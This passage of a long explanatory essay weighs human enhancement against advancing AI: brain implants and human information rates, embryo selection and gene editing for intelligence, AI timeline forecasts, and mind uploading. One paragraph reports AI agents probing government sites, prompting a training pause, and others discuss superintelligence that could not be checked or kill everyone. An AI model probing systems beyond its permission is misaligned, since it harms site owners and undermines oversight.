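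A paralysed person may accept these risks to write to his family again, but someone who can already type has much less to gain. In late October Neuralink announced prototypes that its engineers had built in 72 hours with one participant in a trial for people who have lost their speech. He could ring his wife and talk to her in a synthetic voice. NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* reports that he could also start an agent based on the AI model Grok by thinking "Hey Neuralink" and a task. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) adds that the company published no detailed figures for speed or accuracy. This may be the closest that anyone has come to Musk's symbiosis with AI, but most people can already do the same by talking to their phones.

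### Ten bits a second

Brain implants might eventually transmit information much faster than hands and voices. Musk predicted in 2024 that they would beat existing records by orders of magnitude. The main technical objection is that people may not produce information fast enough to use that speed.

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and ignore variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At about five characters a word and one bit a character, that makes

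2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

A character of English text carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying it means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and then took a little longer to make the moves. If hands were the bottleneck, studying the cube should have been far quicker than turning it. Memory champions have set records of about 18 bits per second for memorising a shuffled pack of cards and about 5 for strings of ones and zeros, both within about a factor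 of two of 10 bits per second.

The senses take in around a billion bits per second, but almost none of it affects what a person does. Zheng and Meister can't explain why. They observe that people seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time, and suggest that this may go back to early animals whose brains had to steer one body towards food. They predict that a brain implant would let Elon Musk communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which he could already do by telephone.

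Neuralink's record of 11.32 is close to that prediction, but this is weak support because moving a single cursor limits anyone's rate, even with a mouse.

The figure of 10 bits per second is very rough, and some of Zheng and Meister's own estimates are higher, including 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for ordinary speech in 17 languages. Even 50 bits per second would be extremely slow compared with a computer. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, which would make the total vastly higher. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for governing or negotiating.

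In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, accepts most of the arithmetic but objects that people care about more than finishing tasks. In a game where a picture of a cat or a dog tells a player where to throw a basketball, the player makes a one-bit choice each time, but the fun is in seeing the picture and making the throw. A blind person may want to see her children's faces, not just hear them described. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost an ability, but it does not suggest that implants would help anyone keep up with AI.

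Angle's company, Paradromics, also claims in *Think Fast* that its device has reached more than 200 bits per second. The company obtained this figure by playing tones to sheep and working out from their brain signals which tones they had heard. The figure shows how much information the electrodes can collect, not how fast the sheep were making decisions.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why an interface can record neural activity much faster than a person can communicate through it. Software can decode only some of the recorded activity, and only some of what it decodes is something the person wants to express. A word may be active in someone's brain because she is about to say it, because she is reading it, or because she has just decided not to say it, so she still has to select and confirm what she means. More electrodes reduce errors and help software predict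 her choice, so the early gains in speed can be large, but speed ultimately depends on how fast she forms and confirms intentions.

Jiang leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that the body has never been able to express. All the existing measurements come from people using natural bodies, and nobody has tested a person with a very fast interface. If the stream exists, Musk could still be right. The cube and card records count against its existence, but not conclusively, because they too come from brains that developed with a slow body.

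### What a perfect interface would gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014). He doubted that healthy people would want brain surgery when they could get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body. The eyes already send information to the brain very quickly, and making sense of it is the hard part. Sending more data would therefore do little good unless someone also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. He also did not expect people to swap thoughts directly, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas.

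Suppose a person takes 100 seconds to make a decision, spending 10 reading and typing and 90 thinking. A perfect interface would remove only the 10 seconds, making the decision 100/90, or about 1.11, times as fast. The table gives the gain for other cases.

| Share of the time spent communicating | Gain from an instant interface |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
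| 95% | 20 times |

A paralysed woman who spells out words by moving her eyes may be in the last row, since she knows what she wants to say long before she finishes saying it. A minister deciding whether to close a hospital is probably in the first row. A device that transforms the woman's life could therefore be of little help to the minister.

Buterin's plan makes most sense for work that consists of many small corrections. Suppose an artist adjusting a picture with an AI tool makes 200 changes, and each takes three seconds to type and one second to judge, for a total of 800 seconds. If the tool could read each correction from her brain, the job would take 200 seconds, a quarter of the time. Any further gain would require her to judge the picture faster. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, so even if the tool responded in a few milliseconds, most of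 each cycle would be the person's reaction time.

Even a fourfold gain would not keep people level with AI for long. If AI systems doubled in speed every year, a person who became four times as fast and then stopped improving would be back where she started, relative to AI, after two years. The 1.11-fold gain would last about eight weeks. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AI systems grow exponentially, their relative strength stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. Either kind of growth leaves people behind unless they can keep improving at the same rate as AI.

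An interface might speed up thinking itself if it could write knowledge or skills into the brain. Jiang doubts that this could work for physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on her own hands, muscles and hearing, which have adjusted to one another through years of practice, so copying a pattern of her brain activity into someone else's brain would not reproduce her ability. Stimulation might still help the other person learn faster. Jiang does not discuss whether an implant could deliver facts or abstract ideas, which would be more useful for keeping pace with AI. Genetic changes are another possible route to faster or better thinking.

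People can have power even if they communicate slowly. Someone using Loom who picks one of four continuations conveys only two bits, but fifty such choices are enough to single out one text among 2¹⁰⁰. A veto needs one bit. Zheng and Meister's telephone would be fast enough for either. Understanding a proposal well enough to decide whether to veto it takes longer, and an implant would not speed that up much.

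### Who would be deciding?

Letting AI do most of the thinking could easily make the 100-second decision much faster. If AI handles 80 of the 90 seconds of thinking almost instantly, the decision takes only 20 seconds, or 10 with a perfect interface. A merged person could then keep up much better with other AI systems. But she would be doing only a ninth of the thinking, and it is not obvious that the decisions would still be hers.

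People can make decisions without doing most of the thinking themselves. A patient who agrees to an operation may understand very little of the surgeon's reasoning, and a minister signs papers that her officials wrote. We still say they decided, because they could have refused. Much of a person's own thinking is also hidden from her. She usually can't say how she recognised a face or why a sentence sounded wrong, but we still consider that thinking hers.

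In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as automatically as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it does the job that memory does for others. If so, an AI system that someone always carries, trusts and consults without effort might also be part of her mind, whether it is in her skull or her pocket, and its thinking would be part of her own.

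Otto's case is easier in one respect, because his notebook contains only what he chose to write. An AI system reaches conclusions its user has never considered, and the company that runs it can change how it reaches them overnight. If somebody rewrote Otto's notebook while he slept, we would say they had tampered with his mind, not that he had changed it.

Jiang's requirement that the person select and confirm what the system expresses would help keep that person in charge. But confirming takes time, and a merged person competing with others will be tempted to do less of it. The problem is worse in Buterin's loop, because nobody can deliberately approve a step every few milliseconds. The machine would have to rely on signals the person has not chosen to send, such as the brain's response to an error. These might guide it quite well, but people often recoil from a proposal at first and accept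 it after thinking it over. A machine that acted on the first response would reject some proposals that the person would have accepted on reflection.

Angle warns that users lose some agency when they leave most of a movement to an AI copilot, even if the robot arm does what they wanted. Zheng and Meister are less concerned. They imagine a paralysed man telling a robot "Siri: sip beer" and leaving the rest to the machine. That seems fine for a drink, since he knows what he asked for and can tell whether he got it. But if he gives an equally short command, such as "Siri: vote for whoever suits me", he may never find out whether the machine chose well.

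The feeling of having made a decision is weak evidence that the decision was one's own. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Someone whose AI system had altered her decision without her noticing might defend it just as sincerely.

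A better test is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted something else, and whether she could discover a mistake and reverse it. The minister passes if she can dismiss a bad adviser and ask for a second opinion. A merged person might fail even though she could overrule her AI system. The people who judged hotel reviews also had the final say, but they were poor at knowing when to use it. If the merged person could no longer work without the system, as some of METR's developers no longer wanted to, she would have little to compare its advice with.

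This standard may be too strict, because plenty of unenhanced people would fail it. They vote as their parents did, buy what they see advertised and seldom look for mistakes. Merging with an honest AI system might help them find out what they want and act on it more consistently, which would give them more control over their lives than they have now. But unenhanced people are influenced by many different sources. If millions of merged people relied on one company's model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and whoever could change the model could change all their minds at once.

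People who do most of their thinking with a company's AI system add to that company's strength and are unlikely to act as a check on it, which matters for a balance of power even if they are all content with their own decisions. Musk controls both Neuralink and the company that makes Grok, the AI system that Neuralink's prototype connects to the brain. An implant that worked with any supplier's AI system would leave its user freer, since she could put the same question to two rival systems and see where they disagreed, though she would have to do some of the thinking herself to decide between them.

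## Could people be made more intelligent in time to matter?

A brain implant can save time on communication, but most of the time spent on a hard decision goes to thinking. Speeding up or improving the thinking would require changing the brain itself. The best-known plan to do this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everybody. They want a worldwide halt to its development. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online companion, they suggest using the halt to make some people more intelligent than Einstein, so that those people could work out how to build a superintelligence safely.

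### Halt first, then smarter researchers

These researchers would have to solve alignment, which means giving an AI system goals that people would still be happy with once it was powerful enough to pursue them. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible, but that today's researchers are a long way from achieving it and bad at judging how far. They compare these researchers to alchemists who thought they were about to turn lead into gold. In most sciences, a mistake like that wastes some careers until experiments correct it. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares expect no chance to recover from the first serious mistake, so they want researchers who can tell beforehand whether an idea will work. Einstein came close to this when he worked out general relativity mainly by reasoning from little evidence. People somewhat more intelligent than him might notice when they were fooling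 themselves.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system clever enough to do so would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They trust enhanced people more because humans come "pre-aligned". The cleverest people have much the same emotions and social motives as everyone else, and a modest increase in intelligence would probably not change that.

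One objection is that greater intelligence may itself change what people value. Education already does this to some extent, since students often come home with different politics or religion. An enhanced researcher might reach moral conclusions that nobody else could follow, and these would be as hard to check as an AI system's proposals. Human kindness also developed among people of roughly similar ability who needed one another, so anyone who fears superintelligent machines should perhaps also be nervous about a person with an IQ of 300 who wants status as much as most people do.

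Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they want only modest enhancement. They would raise intelligence slowly, start with visibly altruistic people, and put them in an institution with good incentives. They accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. This is a fair answer for small changes, but it leaves only a narrow range of enhancement that would work, because the researchers must be different enough to solve a problem no one else has solved while remaining similar enough to other people to be trustworthy.

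Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a different doubt in *New Paper* (2013), a short post about embryo selection. Smarter people might be wiser about AI, but they might also build it sooner, because many people can improve AI systems at once by working on separate parts, whereas alignment seemed harder to divide up. A halt would reduce this danger but not remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, but a brilliant researcher might find a way to build advanced AI with eight.

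The case for a halt is also disputed. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's 2025 review of the book, argues that the case depends on AI jumping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. If AI improves more gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, as they did from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and have less need for people who get everything right the first time. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden jump.

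### Choosing among embryos

The most developed method of genetic enhancement is embryo selection. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait. The parents then use the embryo with the best score. Clinics have long tested embryos in a similar way to avoid diseases caused by a single gene.

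The average gain from choosing the top embryo is

gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*,

where *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the predicted scores among one couple's embryos, and *E*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* embryos will typically be. For ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is 1.54.

Shulman and Bostrom started much of this debate with a calculation in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Assuming a spread of 7.5 IQ points, they calculated a gain of about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, describes this as the difference between a clerical job and a professional one. With a spread of 2, the gain is only about 3 points (1.54 × 2).

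The spread depends on how well the score predicts intelligence. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and brothers and sisters have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people, so

*s* = 15 × *r* × √½,

where *r* is the correlation between the score and intelligence once family background is out of the way. A spread of 7.5 needs a correlation of about 0.71, which means a score that accounts for half of all the variation in intelligence. Nobody had such a score in 2014, and nobody has one now. The 2016 blog post expected researchers to identify the relevant genes within five to ten years, and that time is up.

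Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, did the calculation with a real polygenic score, which accounted for 4.3 per cent of the variation in intelligence. They paired the genomes of real adults and simulated the embryos each couple would produce. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average. Choosing from five, the usual number in a round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

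Even if embryo selection raises IQ on average, the result for any one family is hard to predict. Karavani and colleagues calculated the effect of a much better genetic score, one that accounted for 15 per cent of the variation. Average parents who chose from ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ of about 106, but it could easily be anywhere from 88 to 125, with a one in four chance of being below 100. They also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the best genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

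IVF reduces the gain further, because the best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant or may miscarry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses for two groups of patients and found that, with the scores available in 2016, they reduced a gain of 3 IQ points to less than 1.

### What companies and geneticists claim now

Scores have improved since 2019. Herasight, a company that sells them to parents, reports that its scores correlate at about 0.45 with general intelligence among siblings. By the formula above, that gives a spread of about 4.75 points and a gain of about 7 points from selecting among ten embryos.

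| Embryos | *E*(*n*) | Gain if spread is 2 | Gain if spread is 4.75 | Gain if spread is 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3 | 7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6 | 15 | 24 |

Herasight's figure includes a correction for the imprecision of the intelligence test. Most of the siblings in its study took a 13-question test that lasted a few minutes. A test that short measures intelligence poorly, so a genetic score will seem to predict it less well than it does. The correction is reasonable in principle. Without it, the correlation in that group is about 0.36 and the gain from ten embryos is just under 6 points.

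A geneticist critical of the industry arrived at almost the same number. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, from the newsletter The Infinitesimal, estimates that choosing among ten embryos would gain at most about 6 IQ points, even with an ideal score of the usual kind. The critic and the company seem to disagree more about whether the gain is worth having than about its size. The geneticist points out that when a person retakes an IQ test a month later, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

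Other researchers doubt that the scores work so well within families. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* notes that most studies compare unrelated people. A score may do well in these studies partly because it reflects how parents' genes affect the home they provide, which doesn't help in choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that such family effects are greatest for cognitive and educational traits. Herasight says its score loses only about an eighth of its strength among siblings, but it has not published the full method, so outsiders cannot check the score.

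In the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*, researchers who assessed the technology call its predictions extremely uncertain and estimate the benefit at perhaps a few IQ points. A Live Science article (2026) says that scientists have not agreed how accurate a score should be before parents use it, and that companies face few requirements to disclose which studies they rely on. According to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, most of the research has studied people of Western European ancestry. The scores may therefore work badly for everyone else.

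Most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, as Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses in *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* They also care about health, and an embryo with a good score for intelligence may have a poor one for heart disease. The Carmi Lab warns that genes associated with higher IQ are also associated with anorexia and autism. Selection could therefore change temperament as well as ability, which is a problem for a plan that relies on enhanced people having ordinary motives.

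All these gains are predictions. The first baby whose parents used scores for several traits was born in 2020, so it is too early to tell whether the method produces better scientists.

Suppose selecting from ten embryos does work, and 10,000 babies a year gain 7 points each. About 57 of them would have an IQ above 145, instead of 13 or 14. If IQs worldwide followed the usual bell curve, about 175,000 such children would be born each year without any selection. Selection might be well worth it for a family, but it would barely change the number of exceptionally intelligent people in the world unless a large share of parents did it.

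### Making many more embryos

In the table, going from ten embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. Still, a gain of 15 points would be considerable. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Anomaly says that a priority is in vitro gametogenesis (making eggs or sperm from other cells in a laboratory). Scientists have bred healthy mice this way. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon made human eggs with DNA from skin cells and fertilised them, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

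Laboratory-made eggs and sperm would also allow iterated embryo selection. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less, so several generations could fit into a few years without anyone being born. They expected ordinary selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and iterated selection to make very large changes possible.

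Ideally, five rounds of 7 points each would add 35 points. Real gains would shrink as useful variants ran out, and breeders would have to guard against inbreeding. The final children might also be only distantly related to the people who raised them. The scores come from studies of ordinary people, and nobody knows whether they would still predict anything for a child with a combination of genes that has never existed before. This method does not yet exist, but of all the genetic methods, it is the most likely to produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

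### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose among variants the parents already have, whereas editing could add others. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits differed from the natural variant he was trying to copy and did not reach every cell. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

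He had tried to change one gene, but intelligence depends on thousands. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated that if doctors could safely edit many variants at once, a fairly small number of edits could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of conditions such as coronary artery disease. They cited predictions that such editing will become feasible within three decades. Other scientists replied in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain.

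Intelligence would be harder to edit. *Embryo editing*, a set of rough notes that used genetic studies from around 2015, puts the largest known effects at about half an IQ point per variant. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take 30 successful edits, and probably more, because the first estimates of the largest effects tend to be too high. Many variants in a polygenic score have no effect themselves and help with prediction only because people usually inherit them along with a variant that does. This doesn't matter for selecting embryos, but editing has to change the variant that has the effect. Every edit also risks damage elsewhere in the genome. Anomaly, whose company would benefit if editing stayed out of reach, says that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

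### Editing adults, and drugs

Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Doctors can already edit some adult cells, and in 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing therapy designed for his own rare mutation. The therapy worked in his liver, which readily absorbs the fatty particles that carry the editing machinery. The brain is much harder to reach, and the best evidence that editing can help there comes from animals. In 2025, Alexander Sousa and colleagues corrected single mutations in the brains of newborn mice and relieved a severe movement disorder.

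Raising a healthy adult's intelligence by gene editing would mean making dozens or hundreds of different edits in a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Viruses are usually used to carry the editing tools into the brain, but the immune system may attack a second dose. Some of the genetic variants probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them at 30 might do nothing. Nobody has shown that editing can make an adult animal or person of normal ability more intelligent. If it worked, editing adults would suit Yudkowsky and Soares's plan better than selection, because they could choose people who had already shown good character.

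Drugs are available now. A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten repeats a well-known argument that a safe pill could be valuable even if it helped each person only slightly. If it improved the performance of the world's 10 million scientists by 1 per cent, it would be like adding 100,000 scientists.

Existing pills may do little to make people more intelligent. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues combined the results of many trials in healthy adults and found average improvements on mental tests of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate (Ritalin), with no clear benefit from amphetamine. These effects last for hours, and a better result on a memory test may not lead to better research. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people the harder task of choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit in a rucksack. Those on stimulants worked longer and made more moves,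 but the quality of their effort fell, and people who had done well on a placebo often did worse than average on a drug. Stimulants can help people stay awake and motivated, but there is little evidence that they help people solve problems they couldn't solve before.

The argument about the 100,000 scientists also applies to AI. Once an AI system can do useful research, a company with enough chips can run 100,000 copies of it.

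### How long enhancement takes, and how fast AI is moving

A child whose parents select her as an embryo in early 2027 will be 25 in 2052. AI might speed up the genetics, but it can't do much to shorten childhood. Other genetic methods would take longer. If laboratory-made eggs became available in 2032, the first people to benefit would be 25 in about 2057. If iterated selection began in 2037 and took three years, the first of its children would be 25 in about 2066.

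METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, released in 2023, a time horizon of three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because the tests contain too few long tasks.

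Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, takes about seven doublings. The table shows when AI systems would reach 2,000 hours, counting from March 2026.

| Time for the horizon to double | Date of a year-long horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 months | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | spring 2030 |
| 2 years | early 2040 |
| 3 years 9 months | mid-2052 |

The first row is close to recent estimates, and the second is METR's average for 2019 to 2025. Progress would have to become about eleven times slower for systems to take until 2052. Extending a trend this far is risky, and the tests consist mostly of software tasks, which are easier to mark than most work. A system that finishes a year-long programming job half the time is not a superintelligence. But while the selected child was still a toddler, it would be doing much of the work her parents hoped she might do.

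The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published some of the faster forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) had AI systems taking over AI research in 2027 and reaching superintelligence around the end of that year, although some of its writers expected this to take a few years longer. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If these forecasts are roughly right, no genetic method will matter unless something stops AI development first. Stimulants and AI tools are the only enhancements most people could have by then.

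The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect artificial general intelligence much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the typical expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. The demanding definition required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100, their median date was 2050, when the selected child would be about 23.

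This forecast leaves more room for enhancement than it may seem to. If the chance of arrival this century is 80 per cent, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by then is only about 40 per cent. This is a rough way to combine the answers, but on the experts' view the child would probably grow up first. Even an adult treatment that took until 2040 might be useful for a decade or more.

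But the slow forecast may well be too slow. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute itself said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, the estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, when the child would be about five.

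Even under the slow forecast, people selected from ten embryos would start work with perhaps 3 to 7 extra IQ points each, alongside AI systems that had been improving for 25 years. A few might make important discoveries, but the extra points would not make them as capable as the AI systems. Enhancement could produce people more intelligent than Einstein before such systems arrive only if iterated selection or adult editing succeeds soon and AI progresses more slowly than most recent evidence suggests.

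### What slowing down would buy

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that by the end of that month OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

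These steps could improve safety a lot by giving investigators time to find out what a system does before a company builds a stronger one, but they would hardly help embryo selection produce adults in time. If an agreement halved the speed of progress, so that time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, AI would reach the year-long horizon in late 2030 instead of mid-2028. A complete two-year stop would delay it to mid-2030. The stop would have to last about 24 years for the child selected in 2027 to be 25 by then.

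That is six American presidential terms. Donald Trump said in late September that he would never "stifle" AI, and the accord he signed with six technology companies that week is voluntary. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has lasted more than 50 years, so agreements can last a very long time, but several countries built nuclear weapons anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan cannot run alongside an AI race. Enhanced researchers, they say, would need years or decades to work on alignment, on top of the time it takes to enhance them, and shutting down the AI companies has to come first. They add that people who dislike human enhancement can still support the halt.

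A shorter delay would be more useful to people who are already adults. Two extra years would allow more trials of drugs and implants, but would probably not be enough to develop a way to edit the brain. Governments and companies would also need voters and workers for two more years, and people could use that time to secure legal powers that don't depend on their intelligence.

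## Would an uploaded person still be a person, with a share of power?

People with brain implants or better genes would still think with biological brains. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) doubts that such brains can match machines' speed and capacity in the long run. He thinks people who want to keep pace will probably have to "dispense with [their] biological core entirely", either by replacing the brain piece by piece or by scanning it and running the result on a computer. Integration, the only one of his four options that made people the machines' peers, would therefore end in uploading.

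An upload would have advantages over a biological person. It could run faster on better hardware, copy itself and skip the 20 years of growing up. But people would gain from these advantages only if the upload were one of them and could hold on to power.

### From a brain to a running program

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for uploading in 2008. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the roadmap's three requirements: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a working model, and building computers that can run the model.

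To scan a dead brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and use recordings from living animals to set the numbers in them. They then run the model, ideally in a real or virtual body, and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

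*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

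The table shows how far mapping and recording have got. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | all, in about ten worms | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | most of the brain, but slowly |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 or more | all, in both sexes | tens of thousands |
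| Mouse | 70 million | about 0.2% | about 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | less than a millionth | tiny samples in patients |

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest finished neural map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain remains out of reach.

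Recording the activity of living neurons will probably delay uploading for longer than mapping the brain's wiring will. Technicians can spend years slicing a dead brain, but nobody can record every neuron in a living one, and a wiring map does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning. The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review that similarly concluded that the main obstacle to copying a particular living person is measuring the brain rather than finding enough computing power.

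### The fly on the screen

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* attributes these behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company claims to have connected a complete brain emulation to a body.

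Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The brain model came from earlier research, which had shown that the wiring map could reproduce some of the circuits for feeding and grooming. Eon connected it to a virtual body that another group had built. The walking comes from separate software trained to imitate real flies. The brain model only steers that software, through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to a fly's body, and the engineers set by hand how strongly each signal affects movement. The virtual fly's vision has little effect on its behavior, and it has almost no capacity to learn or get hungry. The Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant (2026) adds that the brain model gives every neuron the same firing threshold, because nobody can measure each neuron's threshold.

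The video is good evidence that a wiring map can link some sensations to the right actions, but it is not evidence that anyone has uploaded a fly. Eon warns against treating it as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. The brain alone might not be enough either. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, which suggests that local circuits share control of behaviour with the brain.

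The closest thing to a model of a human brain is even less like a person. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University, who ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The researchers guessed its wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of connections.

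Sceptics often point out that no one has built a convincing digital worm, although scientists first mapped a worm's 302 neurons in 1986. State of Brain Emulation, the website of the 2025 report, acknowledges the objection. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record because they wriggle, so success with fish or flies could come first. He thinks a good model of such an animal could exist in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a human brain model could follow in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

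Most forecasts put human-level AI earlier than that. AI systems might then speed up the work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum memo, estimates that even superintelligent AI would need about a year, and probably more, because preparing tissue and growing neurons for experiments take time. People would also be relying on the same AI systems whose power they hoped to balance to take their brains apart and rebuild them.

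Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains. Such a model would have a human kind of mind, but it would not be an upload of any particular person, so no one's memories or claim to a vote would carry over to it.

### Would anyone be in there?

Even a perfect copy of a person would be a poor way to keep people in power if it had no experiences. Biological theorists of consciousness think that only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think that anything with the right organisation can be. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either.

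In his main argument, he imagines replacing a woman's brain bit by bit. A tiny machine learns what one neuron does and takes its place, then others do the same until the whole brain is artificial. Each replacement responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did, so the woman behaves just as she would have anyway and still says that she is conscious.

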